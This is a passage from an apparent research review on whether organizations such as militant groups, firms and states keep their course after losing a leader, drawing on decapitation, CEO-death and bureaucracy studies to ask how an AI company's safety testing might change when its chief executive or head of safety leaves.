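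Other findings conflict with this. *Terrorist retaliation* (Hepworth, 2014) found no significant change in the type, target or frequency of attacks after the killing of top al-Qaeda leaders. Johnston found that insurgent attacks were more likely to fall after a successful removal than after a failed attempt. *Older and Wiser* (Logan, Crayne and colleagues, 2025) studied 120 leaders of 77 groups and found that groups with longer-serving leaders aimed a larger share of their attacks at poorly defended, or "soft", targets. This fits poorly with Abrahms's argument that experience teaches leaders restraint, though junior members could still be more violent because of ambition or a lack of resources.

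Together, these studies make it plausible that some groups became more violent because they lost a restraining leader, but they don't establish this as a general rule.

### Leaders who wanted more violence

Abrahms makes an exception for Islamic State in Northeastern University's *Why drone strikes on leaders are a good tactic for fighting ISIS* (2022). He contrasts the group with Hezbollah and al-Qaeda, whose leaders he thinks restrain their members. Islamic State's leaders favoured mass-casualty attacks on civilians, so he sees little risk that losing one would make the group worse.

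A leader who gives few orders can't do much to restrain others either. Rigterink found the largest increases in attacks by al-Qaeda and the Taliban, the groups that relied most on central control. The principal-agent account predicts this, but the finding is weak support because these two groups' attack trends already differed from the other groups' before the strikes.

A review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, describes Abrahms's argument that decentralization can make a rebel group more flexible and resilient but also do it serious political harm, because its leaders struggle to rein in violent members. An organization that copes easily with losing its leader may be one whose leader never restrained its members much.

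### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how these cases fit together. Suppose that an organization's caution, on a scale from 0 to 10, is

caution = cL + (1 − c)S

where L is the level of caution the leader wants, S is the level the staff want, and c is the leader's control, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The numbers below are invented and don't describe any real company.

| Situation | L | S | c | Caution |
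|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious leader, less cautious staff | 8 | 5 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| Like-minded successor with weaker control | 8 | 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 |
| Incautious successor with full authority | 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Incautious leader, more cautious staff | 3 | 6 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| The same preferences, with weaker control | 3 | 6 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In the first row, the leader restrains the staff. When that leader leaves, caution falls even if the successor wants the same things, because the staff get more of their own way. It falls much further if the successor is incautious and inherits all the old leader's authority. An incautious successor with weak control would lower caution less, to 4.2 at c = 0.4.

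In the last two rows, the staff are more careful than the leader, so weaker control raises caution from 3.6 to 4.8. In general, if preferences stay the same, caution changes by the change in control multiplied by L − S. A loss of control therefore does not change caution when the leader and staff want the same level of it.

The formula holds the staff's preferences fixed, but a trusted leader's departure might prompt the most cautious employees to leave too. If their exit lowered S from 5 to 4, caution under the like-minded successor with weak control would be 5.6 instead of 6.2.

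A binding rule can set a minimum level of caution, for example by requiring certain tests before every release, whatever the leader and staff want. If the rule guarantees a caution of 6, the incautious successor in the third row can lower the organization's caution only to 6, not to 3.4. The fall from 7.4 to 6.2 would still happen, because both figures are above the minimum. Such a rule limits the worst outcomes but doesn't preserve the extra care that a particular leader insisted on.

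### Applying this to an AI company

How losing a leader affects an AI company's caution depends on whom the leader was restraining. Those people may not be subordinates. A chief executive may be resisting investors who want faster releases, and a head of safety may be resisting the chief executive. An outsider would need to know what each of them wanted on each question, since the same executive could be stricter than the staff about withholding a dangerous model but laxer about how long to test an ordinary one.

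Records of past disagreements would be the best evidence of whether a leader restrained others. If a chief executive repeatedly delayed models that the product teams wanted to release, losing that person would probably make the company less careful. If researchers had to press the chief executive for each delay, the loss might do no harm, or might even help. Staff loyalty doesn't show whether a leader was a restraint. Most of OpenAI's employees backed Sam Altman when the board dismissed him in 2023, but they could have done so whether they wanted more caution than Altman did or less.

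Losing a leader probably weakens control less in a company than in a militant group. A new chief executive doesn't have to hide, can write to every employee immediately, and can fire people who ignore instructions. The successor's preferences should therefore matter more than they do in the conflict studies, and a confident successor who cares less about safety may be more dangerous than a careful one who struggles to get staff to follow instructions. A new head of safety is in a weaker position than a new chief executive because they may need the chief executive's support to stop a release.

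One would also need to know who can change the company's safety rules. Rules that the chief executive can rewrite alone give little protection against a less cautious successor.

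## Leader effects in companies, research teams and governments

Ordinary companies, laboratories and governments resemble AI companies more than militant groups do. They work in the open, pay their staff and usually have a procedure for filling an empty post. Researchers can also measure more than their survival, and have studied what happens to profits, share prices, scientific output and economic growth when the person in charge falls ill or dies.

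### Chief executives in hospital

In *Do CEOs Matter*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) matched hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. A ten-day hospital stay by the chief executive lowered a firm's operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8 percent of its average level. Investment and asset growth fell too, and financial distress became more likely.

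This is a surprisingly large effect for ten days, but people who go into hospital are off work for much longer than the stay itself. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with an average of seven for those with no hospital stay.

The same person runs the firm before and after the illness, so the comparison doesn't mix up the effect of a good chief executive with that of a good firm. Causation could still run the other way, since poor results might make an executive ill, or an executive might wait for a slow year to have an operation. But Bennedsen and colleagues found similar effects when they looked only at illnesses that medical research doesn't link to stress, and when they looked only at the deadliest diseases, for which few people would postpone treatment.

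Hospital stays by other senior managers had about half the effect of a chief executive's. The effect of a chief executive's stay was large in fast-growing firms and in industries with highly educated staff, descriptions that seem to fit AI companies. It was also large in family firms and firms without a board. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches, describes the firms as small and medium-sized, so the figures may not apply to a company with thousands of employees.

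A hospital stay also leaves the chief executive's job only partly done, and no one new takes it over. The study therefore measures what a firm loses when its chief executive stops working, which could be a lot even if many other people could do the job equally well. To measure how replaceable someone is, a study would have to look at permanent departures.

### Founders who die

In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter* (2015), Becker and Hvide studied 16,127 Norwegian companies that started between 1999 and 2007 with at least one employee and a majority owner, whom they treated as the founder. In 205 of these companies, the founder died before the end of 2010. Becker and Hvide paired each one with a similar company that started in the same year and whose founder lived, then compared how the two changed.

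Becker and Hvide found that a founder's death reduced a company's survival by about 25 percent and doubled its chance of going bankrupt. Sales fell steeply, and employment fell by less. There was no sign of recovery four or five years later, although they had expected the dip to be temporary.

Losing any leader suddenly is disruptive, so the researchers compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their companies with the deaths of those who had not. The founders' deaths did much more harm. Companies in which a relative of the founder also owned a stake seemed to cope better, but they made up less than 6 percent of the sample.

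The effect was weaker in companies more than seven years old. It was strong in all but the largest fifth of companies, where Becker and Hvide found none, possibly because those companies varied so much. But even the second-largest fifth had only five to eight employees. The published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths and reports an effect in larger startups, where sales fell by about 60 percent on average. Some frontier AI companies are young enough for these results to be worrying, but all are far bigger than the companies in the study.

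Startups can also depend on people who never led them. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) used data on all American startups to study the premature deaths of employees who had joined in a company's first year. Losing one of them made the company considerably smaller. This fits the idea that someone can be key because of what they know.

Most founders are alive when they leave their companies, and these departures are harder to interpret than deaths. Glenn Carroll's 1984 study found that newspapers were more likely to close after their founding publisher was replaced, but struggling newspapers may also be more likely to change publishers. Noam Wasserman found that founders of internet startups, by contrast, tended to lose the chief executive's job after a success, such as finishing a product or raising money. A company that does well under its new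 chief executive may therefore have been doing well already.

Heather Haveman and Mukti Khaire (2004) considered ideology as one factor that might determine whether losing a founder endangers an organization. People who joined because they believed in the founder may leave when the founder does, or they may believe in the cause strongly enough to carry on. Either could happen at AI companies that recruit people with a promise to develop AI safely.

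### Share prices after sudden deaths

When a chief executive dies suddenly, shareholders have to judge quickly how that person compares with the likely successor. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017), in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, studied 240 sudden deaths of chief executives at American public companies between 1950 and 2009. For each company, they used about a year of earlier trading to predict how the share price would have moved without the death, then subtracted that prediction from the actual movement.

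Over four days, share prices fell after 140 of the chief executives' deaths and rose after 100, and the average change was −0.3 percent. Ignoring direction, the average movement rose from 3.02 percent in 1950–1969 to 5.22 percent in 1970–1989 and 7.89 percent in 1990–2009. Quigley and colleagues conclude that shareholders have come to see chief executives as more important.

Part of that movement is ordinary noise, since share prices move in any four days. The study also covers the deaths of board chairs who were not chief executives, which gives a rough way to allow for this noise. Prices moved by 2.44 percent after those deaths in the first period and 4.29 percent in the last. If chairs hardly matter, the extra movement due to a chief executive's death grew from about 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points. The increase still looks real on this comparison, but prices also came to move more after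 the deaths of chairs, who have less influence.

Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023) also estimate the extra movement at 3.6 percent in *Good and Bad CEOs*, using 152 sudden CEO deaths between 1980 and 2012. The average change in share price was again small, but the price fell by at least 13 percent in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11 percent in another tenth.

| Chief executive who died suddenly | Average four-day change in share price |
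|---|---|
| Under 59 | −3.4% |
| Over 65 | +4.4% |
| Young founder | −5.9% |
| Old founder | +7.0% |
| Chief executive of a company in the smallest third | −6.7% |
| Chief executive of a company in the largest third | +1.6% |

Founders may produce bigger reactions because they have more control and are harder to dismiss, which makes a good founder more valuable and a bad one more harmful.

Shareholders' reactions to the deaths predicted how companies later performed. Over the following three years, companies in the third with the worst price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, while those in the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Profitability hardly changed on average after a sudden death, but the changes at individual companies were unusually large in both directions. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce had earlier studied 109 deaths and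 found no unusual change in performance. Jenter and colleagues argue that gains and losses in that study had cancelled out.

The same thing could happen with safety. If half of all AI companies became more careful after losing a chief executive and half became less careful, the average would not change, but the departures would have mattered at every company.

Jenter and colleagues also examined 297 deaths that followed a known illness. Profitability did not change unusually afterwards, and neither did its spread. The illness may have given these companies time to prepare, but it also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Jenter and colleagues also cite Sauvagnat and Schivardi's research on Italian firms, in which executives' deaths did harm only where the local labor market was thin. This is a concern for AI companies because few people have experience running safety work on the most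 capable models.

### Splitting performance between leaders and circumstances

Most chief executives don't die in office, so much of the research uses ordinary company records instead. Its main method is variance decomposition, which divides the differences in performance across companies and years among several possible sources. Diamond (2026) gives simple examples of these sources. Most companies do better in a boom year, some industries are more profitable than others, and Procter & Gamble has been profitable for more than a century and a half under many different leaders. The "CEO effect" is the part that coincides with a particular chief executive's time in office after allowing for the rest:

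profit in a given year = overall average + year + industry + company + chief executive + remainder

Researchers usually add the sources one at a time, in that order, and record how much each improves the model's R², the share of the variance that the model accounts for. Lieberson and O'Connor started this line of work in 1972. As Fox (2006), in *The limited (but real) impact of the CEO*, summarizes it, they argued that who ran a company mattered far less than which company and industry it was. Later estimates of the CEO effect have mostly been near 15 percent, according to Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*. In one typical result they cite, the year accounted for 3.6 percent of the variance in profitability, the industry for 11.8, the company for 19.1 and the chief executive for 13.4. That leaves 52.1 percent unexplained.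 (They give the unexplained share as 47.9 percent, but that is the sum of the other four.)

The estimated CEO effect depends heavily on the order in which companies and chief executives are added to the model. In Quigley and Graffin's own data, it is 18 percent if chief executives are added last and 52.8 percent if they are added first. Most chief executives in the data ran only one company, so it is hard to separate the effect of a good company from the effect of good leaders. Adding chief executives last attributes any overlap between the two effects to the company.

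That choice is cautious, but it could hide the influence that matters most here. Suppose a founder sets up strict safety testing and every successor keeps it. The model would attribute the testing to the company, even though it would never have existed without the founder.

### How much of the leader's share is chance

In *How much do CEOs really matter*, Fitza (2017) defends his 2014 objection that much of the CEO effect is luck. He had replaced companies' real profits with random numbers and run the usual analysis. CEOs still appeared to explain 13.3 percent of the variance in the random numbers, compared with 17.7 percent in real profits.

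For example, if a company rolled a die each year to set its profits, one chief executive might average 4.3 over three years and the next might average 2.7 over the following three. The model would attribute the difference to the executives, although it was due to chance.

The size of this illusion is easy to work out. With pure noise, each variable added to the model explains on average 1/(N − 1) of the variance, where N is the number of observations. Quigley and Graffin's data cover 20,348 company-years, with 1,399 companies and 3,627 chief executives. Identifying the chief executives therefore adds 2,228 variables to those that identify the companies, and chance alone should give a CEO effect of

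2,228 / 20,347 ≈ 11 percent

They found this when they repeated Fitza's experiment. They replied that researchers should use either a method that corrects for the number of variables, such as adjusted R², or a multilevel model, which accounts for the grouping of chief executives within companies and companies within industries. With either method, the effect disappears in random data but remains in real data.

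| Analysis | CEO effect, real profits | CEO effect, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza, ordinary R² | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, ordinary R² | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted R² | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

This is a good answer if luck starts afresh each year, as it did in Fitza's random numbers, but real luck often lasts. A popular product can raise profits for five years, and whoever is in charge gets the credit. Fitza replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use.

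Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, designed a test that allows for lasting luck. They keep the length of each leader's term but shuffle the order in which the leaders served, then check whether the real order fits the results better than the shuffled ones do. When they shuffled the terms of American mayors, the mayors still appeared to explain 61 percent of the variation in city employment. Adjusted R², the correction that Quigley and Graffin used, only reduced this to 52.5 percent, so it doesn't remove lasting luck.

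Using this test, Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect company performance. They found clear effects for sports coaches and national leaders, so the test can detect leaders who matter.

The method can miss smaller effects. In simulations, it reliably detected leaders who accounted for 15 percent of the variation in most of the settings studied, but not leaders who accounted for 5 percent. It also counts only what happens during a leader's term, so it would miss the later influence of a founder whose testing rules stay in place after they leave. Like Jones and Olken's test, it finds no effect if successors closely resemble the leaders they replace.

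The sudden deaths are better evidence that some chief executives matter, because researchers don't have to separate a leader's effect from a long run of luck. But Berry and Fowler's result suggests the effect is modest compared with everything else that affects profits at a typical large company.

Fewer studies cover managers just below the chief executive, the level at which most heads of safety work. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other top managers between 2004 and 2017, and found that the other managers had important but smaller effects. They used variance decomposition too, so lasting luck may have inflated the estimates for both groups.

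### When a star scientist dies

AI companies are also research organizations, and a scientist can shape colleagues' work without managing them. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied 112 leading academic scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After the deaths, the scientists' co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

Azoulay and colleagues later studied whole research fields. After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star's leadership of the field while the star was alive.

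A dominant safety researcher at an AI company could make close colleagues more productive while discouraging other approaches. But the newcomers in these studies already had their own laboratories and funding, whereas company researchers can take over a dead colleague's research area only if management keeps funding it. The finding that close collaborators lose therefore probably applies to companies better than the finding that outsiders benefit.

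### National leaders and the limits on their power

Jones and Olken studied national leaders' deaths and found that economic growth changed afterwards by more than chance would explain. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect appeared in autocracies but not in democracies.

Their assassination study similarly found that countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies after an autocrat was assassinated than after an autocrat survived an attempt. Successful attempts on democratic leaders had no such effect on the country's institutions, probably because courts, legislatures and elections limit what a democratic leader can do, so losing one changes less.

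Other economists dispute parts of this. According to Berry and Fowler, Easterly and Pennings found that leaders' effects on growth vary at least as much in democracies as in autocracies. On their account, growth varies more in autocracies, but leaders are responsible for less of that variation. Besley and colleagues found that growth falls by an average of 0.2 percentage points a year in the five years after an unexpected change of leader. If only the leader's quality changed, gains and losses should roughly balance, so some of the effect Jones and Olken measured may come from the disruption itself.

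Berry and Fowler's own test is less sensitive to disruption and uses all changes of leader, including ordinary ones. With it, they too found that national leaders affect growth, and more so in autocracies than in democracies. On balance, this difference seems more likely to be real than not.

Companies show a similar pattern. Leaders had large effects in Danish firms without a board, and share prices reacted strongly to the deaths of American founders. But firms without boards also tend to be small, and autocracies differ from democracies in many ways besides the limits on their leaders, so neither comparison isolates the effect of those limits. According to *Do CEOs Matter* in MIT Sloan Management Review, Wasserman and two colleagues at Harvard proposed that a leader's effect also depends on how many resources the company has available. Frontier AI companies have a great deal of money for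 their leaders to direct.

Berry and Fowler found that American state governors influence crime and their states' taxes and spending, but not overall prosperity. A governor signs the budget but doesn't control the economy. How long an AI company tests a model is much more like a budget than an economy, since the company can decide it directly. Leaders may therefore affect safety practices more than profits, and studies of profits could understate how much safety practices depend on leaders.

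However, constraining a chief executive isn't always protective, because a board that can block cuts to testing can also stop a careful executive from delaying a release.

### Iran in 2026

Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, died in American and Israeli airstrikes on February 28, 2026, at the start of a war. About a week later, with the war still going on, Iran appointed his son Mojtaba to succeed him, as Hafezi and McDowall (2026) report in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*.

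It is much less clear whether the new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, inherited his father's authority. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported that a group of military, religious and civilian figures had led decision-making since the killing. Mojtaba had not appeared in public. In August, Perry (2026) reported in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* that Israeli officials believed he was still badly wounded. Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei* says he had issued about a dozen written messages by early June, which repeated his father's confrontational ideology.

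In *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran’s regime*, Vatanka (2026) considered the succession less important than the growing power of the Revolutionary Guards, an elite branch of Iran’s armed forces. American intelligence agencies expected the government to survive in a weaker but more hardline form.

Khamenei may have been restraining the Guards, as some militant leaders seem to have restrained their members. But a war would strengthen a country's military and harden its politics even if its leader survived. Other senior Iranian leaders also died. The successor was the old leader's son and had reportedly been second-in-command in his office, so it is not surprising that the messages stayed consistent. Much of the evidence comes from foreign officials, some of them Iran's enemies, and covers only about six months. The case shows that a state can fill a post within days while power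 moves elsewhere, but not how often this happens.

### The missing measure of care

Nearly all these studies measure profit, survival or output rather than how careful an organization is to avoid causing harm. A company that cuts its safety tests may save money and grow faster, and most of these studies would record that as an improvement.

The closest measure comes from ratings of corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary efforts to benefit people other than a company's owners. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes*, found that chief executives account for about 30 percent of the variance in these ratings at American companies. The figure was similar for each of the six categories, including products, employees and the environment, and when they looked only at changes of chief executive that had outside causes.

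The 30 percent effect on responsibility is about twice the usual CEO effect on profits, but much of the difference comes from the method. Wernicke and colleagues used a technique from *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014). It compares chief executives with the situation they inherited, while older methods compare them with the company's long-run average. Suppose a company scores 5 under one chief executive, 10 under the next and 12 under a third. The second executive's effect is 1 point under the older methods, because the average is 9, but 5 points under the newer one, because their predecessor scored 5. The newer method gives a CEO effect on profits of 38.5 percent, so the 30 percent doesn't show that chief executives influence responsibility more than profit.

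Wernicke and colleagues argue that luck matters less for responsibility ratings, because companies choose how responsibly to behave. That is reasonable, but the ratings may contain errors, and new laws or public pressure can make a company's score drift for years, so Fitza's objection still partly applies.

They also found that chief executives had more influence over responsible activities than irresponsible ones. If the same is true of AI companies, a new chief executive might change spending on safety research more than how often the company releases a harmful model. But the ratings cover such different things that they are weak evidence about AI. A company could score well for community work and generous treatment of employees and still release a model that its own testers thought was dangerous.

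## Succession, age and bureaucratization as predictors of continuity

A regulator can't use averages over many organizations to determine whether a particular AI company will keep testing its models properly after its head of safety leaves. The regulator needs signs that are visible before that departure. Research on militant groups and on organizations in general suggests four possible signs: an organization's age, its size, how much it relies on formal rules and roles, and whether it has a way of replacing its leaders.

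### What the predictors measure

To measure an organization's age, researchers have to choose a starting date. Price used a militant group's first attack because he often couldn't verify when a secret organization had formed. Jordan did much the same, as she explained in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. A company's founding date is public, but a merged company may have more than one.

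Size is a headcount. Jordan counted active members, while Price thought that his broad bands were probably more accurate than exact figures.

Bureaucratization is the growth of written rules, defined offices, a hierarchy and an administrative staff. It is much harder to measure from outside. Price thought a militant group's structure was often impossible to verify, so he recorded only whether the group had one leader or several. He admitted this was a weak measure, and it did not significantly predict how long groups lasted.

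Jordan expects older and larger groups to have more bureaucracy, so age and size partly stand in for it in her statistics. They are imperfect substitutes because a twelve-year-old company with 2,000 employees probably has written procedures, but its founder may still make every important decision.

Price's and Jordan's statistics don't directly measure readiness for succession, which includes having someone able to take over, a rule for choosing that person, and staff who will follow them. Organizations don't always have all three. Al-Qaeda had an obvious successor to Osama bin Laden in his long-time deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, yet Price notes that the group took a month and a half to name him. Colin Clarke, in a review included in *Book Review Roundtable* (Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues, 2021), thought that Zawahiri had struggled to inspire the same allegiance as bin Laden.

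### How authority passes from a person to an office

People's reasons for obeying one leader affect whether they will obey the next. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three types of authority by why people obey. Under legal authority, they obey because a set of rules gives the leader's office the right to issue the order. Under traditional authority, they obey whoever holds a position that custom has long respected. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person whose exceptional qualities they trust. Weber didn't expect to find any of these types in a pure form.

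Charismatic authority is the hardest kind to pass on because followers gave their trust to one person. To outlast its founder, a movement has to raise money regularly, pay its staff and settle who gives orders next. In *Economy and Society*, Weber (1978) calls this change the routinization of charisma and describes how disciples and volunteers become priests or salaried officials, and how the movement comes to resemble an ordinary organization.

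Some of a founder's charisma may pass to the office they held. The sociologist William Swatos gives the example of ordained clergy, whose official acts believers treat as sacred regardless of the person's moral character. But Weber warned that this transfer usually brings conflict, because people don't quickly forget their personal ties to the founder. At an AI company, a new head of safety might use the authority of the position to approve a release that an early employee insists the founder would never have approved.

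Weber thought bureaucracy had spread because it was technically better than any other way of running an organization. He listed its main features as fixed duties for each office, a hierarchy in which higher offices supervise lower ones, written files, trained full-time officials, and general rules that a newcomer can learn.

If an AI company organized its safety office as a bureaucracy in Weber's sense, the office would have a fixed duty to test every model and a defined power to delay a release. Its records would let a new employee repeat any earlier test. It would set its danger thresholds before seeing a model's results, because in Weber's account a bureaucratic agency settles a whole class of cases by rule instead of deciding each one as a favor.

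When someone leaves a post in a developed bureaucracy, a superior always appoints a replacement. The superior isn't normally entitled to take over the work of the post, although Weber was cautious about extending this point beyond government. A chief executive who left the top safety job empty and personally approved each release would violate both principles.

Weber also thought officials' habits mattered more than their files. He mocked the anarchist idea that burning the public records would end the old order, because he thought people would keep following the rules they were used to. If he was right, a company that keeps its safety framework but loses the staff who were used to applying it has lost the more important of the two.

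His most striking example of continuity is Otto von Bismarck, who dominated German politics until 1890. Bismarck had pushed out every independent-minded minister, so his remaining colleagues depended on him completely. When he resigned, he was surprised to see them keep running their departments much as before. But the departments' survival didn't preserve his policies. Within months, the new government let his secret treaty with Russia lapse.

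### Why new organizations fail and old ones resist change

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that new organizations fail more often than old ones, a pattern he called the liability of newness. According to the passage quoted in *Liability of Newness*, he thought that people in new organizations, and especially in new types of organization, still have to learn their roles. The staff may also be strangers to one another, and customers have no record to judge the organization by.

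The point about new types applies particularly well to AI safety. A hospital that loses its chief pharmacist can hire someone who has done the same job elsewhere for twenty years, but a new head of safety at an AI company may have to work out what the role involves while doing it.

Stinchcombe also thought that organizations keep much of their original form, even when people try to change it, according to Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations*. A company that began as a small research laboratory might therefore still leave decisions about testing to individual researchers long after it began selling to millions of people.

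Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that organizations become harder to change because people prefer to deal with ones that perform reliably and can account for what they have done. To do both, an organization has to reproduce the same structure day after day, and the routines that make this possible also make change difficult. Hannan and Freeman called this structural inertia.

In Kelly and Amburgey's (1991) diagram of the theory, established goals and standard routines make an organization's structure reproducible, which creates inertia. Inertia makes the organization less likely to attempt changes to its core, which raise its risk of failure. Age and size both affect this process, although Hannan and Freeman found the effect of size harder to determine.

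*Age-Related Structural Inertia* (2014) defines this kind of inertia more exactly, as a decline in the maximum speed at which an organization can change its structure as it gets older. The paper adds that most explanations attribute this decline to something that changes with age, such as size, complexity or routines, and not to age itself. If routines are the cause, a ten-year-old company that has never developed them should be no more stable than a new one.

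Inertia could help a safety practice outlast its leader, but it mainly protects the core of an organization. Hannan and Freeman define the core as goals, forms of authority, central technology and marketing strategy. A company could change none of these and still cut its safety testing from six weeks to four days. Testing would be harder to cut if it were tied to the core, for example if the company's main customers had bought its models on the understanding that it tested them thoroughly.

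### Jordan's theory of resilience

In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, Jordan (2014) theorizes that whether a militant group survives the loss of its leader depends on its bureaucratization and communal support. She argues in an article for CTC at West Point that an administrative staff, a hierarchy and stable rules make succession clearer and keep a group working through a shock. She later adds standard operating procedures to this list in The Cipher Brief.

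Communal support, or help from the population around a group, supplies money and recruits and can also keep the group's beliefs alive. Jordan argues that religious and separatist ideas usually have roots in a community, so they don't depend on one leader to express them. A Marxist or fascist group may have a doctrine that hardly anyone outside it shares, which makes the leader more important.

Her main example is Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement. Israel killed two of its top leaders in 2004, and Hamas won the Palestinian legislative elections two years later. Hamas had a bureaucratic hierarchy at the top, a network of local branches, and schools and social services that won it public support. The case fits the theory well, but Hamas had both bureaucracy and public support, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

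Craig Whiteside writes in the review collection that al-Qaeda in Iraq, the predecessor of Islamic State, set out standard qualifications for future leaders after its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, died in 2006. It replaced him with a little-known bureaucrat who met them. The next leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, was also obscure when he took over. After Baghdadi died in 2019, Islamic State announced a successor without revealing his real name, and none of its foreign branches withdrew their allegiance.

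Whiteside concludes that Islamic State had attached authority to the position instead of the person, much as Weber described. This is good evidence that even a violent, secretive organization can make succession routine, but weaker evidence that it could keep to its course. By the time Baghdadi died, Islamic State had lost the territory it once governed, so its branches stayed loyal to a group that could no longer do much of what it had set out to do.

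Continuity may also depend on people well below the leader. Clarke's review cites research on al-Qaeda's middle managers, who connected its leadership with its ordinary members and kept it working as one organization. In an AI company, the equivalent might be the people who schedule tests and know which results to distrust. If they stay, a new head of safety has much less to rebuild.

Jordan's statistics are less persuasive than her case studies. She found that older and larger groups coped better with losing a leader, but that doesn't show bureaucracy was the reason. A group that has lasted thirty years is evidently hard to destroy, perhaps because it has rich backers or a weak opponent. Older groups would then do better after losing a leader even if their rules and offices contributed nothing.

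An AI company and its safety practices may draw communal support from different groups. Investors and customers support the company, while the people who want thorough testing are more likely to be outside researchers, officials and some of the staff. A company could therefore have enough support to survive almost any departure while its safety practices had very little support.

### From militant groups to AI companies

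Price's theory is about why militant groups should depend on their leaders more than other organizations do. Using his results to predict what will happen at an AI company requires an argument with four premises, and only the first three are his:

1. Losing a leader does lasting damage if the leader matters to the organization's success and is hard to replace.
2. Groups that are violent, clandestine and values-based meet both conditions.
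3. Ordinary firms mostly don't.
4. Frontier AI companies resemble these groups more than they resemble ordinary firms.

The first premise is reasonable as long as "success" means whatever an outsider cares about. A chief executive might greatly affect a company's profits but have little effect on how it tests its models, or the reverse.

Price supports the second premise partly by comparing drug cartels, which are violent and secretive but exist to make money. He argues that this profit motive makes their leaders easy to replace, and points out that the killing of Pablo Escobar, head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993 did no catastrophic damage to the cocaine industry. But the Medellín cartel itself fell apart and rivals took over its business, so Escobar's death doesn't show that a profit-seeking group can easily replace its leader.

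Price supports the third premise by arguing that a firm's structure, board, regulation and market leave its leader little room to make a difference. He adds that firms tend to select similar kinds of people as chief executives, which hides whatever effect a different kind of leader might have. The second reason hardly applies to the leading AI companies, because founders still run them and were not picked from a list of conventional candidates. How much the first reason applies depends on how much power a company's board actually has.

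The fourth premise needs a separate answer for each of Price's three features.

| Feature | Why Price thinks it makes leaders matter more | How far it fits AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | Danger binds members together, and leaders with no legal authority must rely on charisma | Not at all |
| Clandestine | Leaders avoid writing things down, train no rivals and control what members know | Partly |
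| Values-based | Members follow a vision that few successors can express | Partly, and more in some teams than in others |

AI companies aren't violent, and a new chief executive has legal authority from the first day, which removes one of Price's strongest reasons.

AI companies resemble the groups Price describes more closely in their secrecy. They guard their models and training methods and may let only a few employees see the most sensitive work, so they can lose knowledge when one of those employees leaves. But Price's groups avoid keeping records in case the government finds them. A company can keep secrets from its rivals and still write them down, store them securely and train a deputy.

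Price also thinks that militant leaders are reluctant to train successors because they fear a coup. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, prepared none of his lieutenants to take command. A chief executive could have the same fear, but a board can insist on a succession plan, and no one had that power over Guzmán.

The third feature is the hardest to apply to AI companies, because they both pursue a mission and seek profit. Price argues that money attracts a steady supply of would-be leaders to a profit-seeking organization, whereas a values-based one needs someone who can inspire people to make sacrifices. Frontier AI companies can offer a new chief executive enormous pay, but they also recruit people who say they came because AI might be dangerous.

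The balance probably differs between teams within each company. A sales team has a recognizable commercial goal, so a competent outsider could lead it. Members of a safety team may have joined because they believed in one person's account of the risks. By Price's reasoning, the safety team's leader should be harder to replace than the sales team's, even though the company as a whole looks like an ordinary business.

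### Two undefined terms

Jordan objects that Price never clearly defines "charisma" or "values-based". Without a definition of charisma, a researcher can't tell which groups depend on it. She thinks only some militant groups do, since Weber described other kinds of authority and explained how charisma can become routine. She also points out that secret groups sometimes build bureaucracies. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept extensive records despite the risk to its security, because the records made it more efficient and helped it look legitimate.

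Jordan makes a similar criticism of the label "values-based." Price applies it to every militant group, so it can't explain why some collapse after losing a leader and others survive. Militant groups also offer members money or a sense of belonging, and their leaders can bargain with followers as well as inspire them. Jordan adds that Price doesn't say when members have absorbed a group's beliefs well enough to manage without the person who taught them.

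These are good objections, and they apply just as strongly to AI companies. Almost any of them could be classed as values-based from its mission statement or as profit-based from its accounts. A better test would look at behavior, such as whether staff had turned down higher pay elsewhere, whether they had challenged their leader for departing from the mission, and whether different teams gave the same account of what the mission required. A mission that only the founder could explain would be unlikely to survive the founder's departure in a recognizable form.

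Price found that religious groups were 77 percent less likely to end than nationalist groups, but almost five times more likely than nationalist groups to end after losing a leader. He attributes the latter to the leader's role in interpreting the group's goals.

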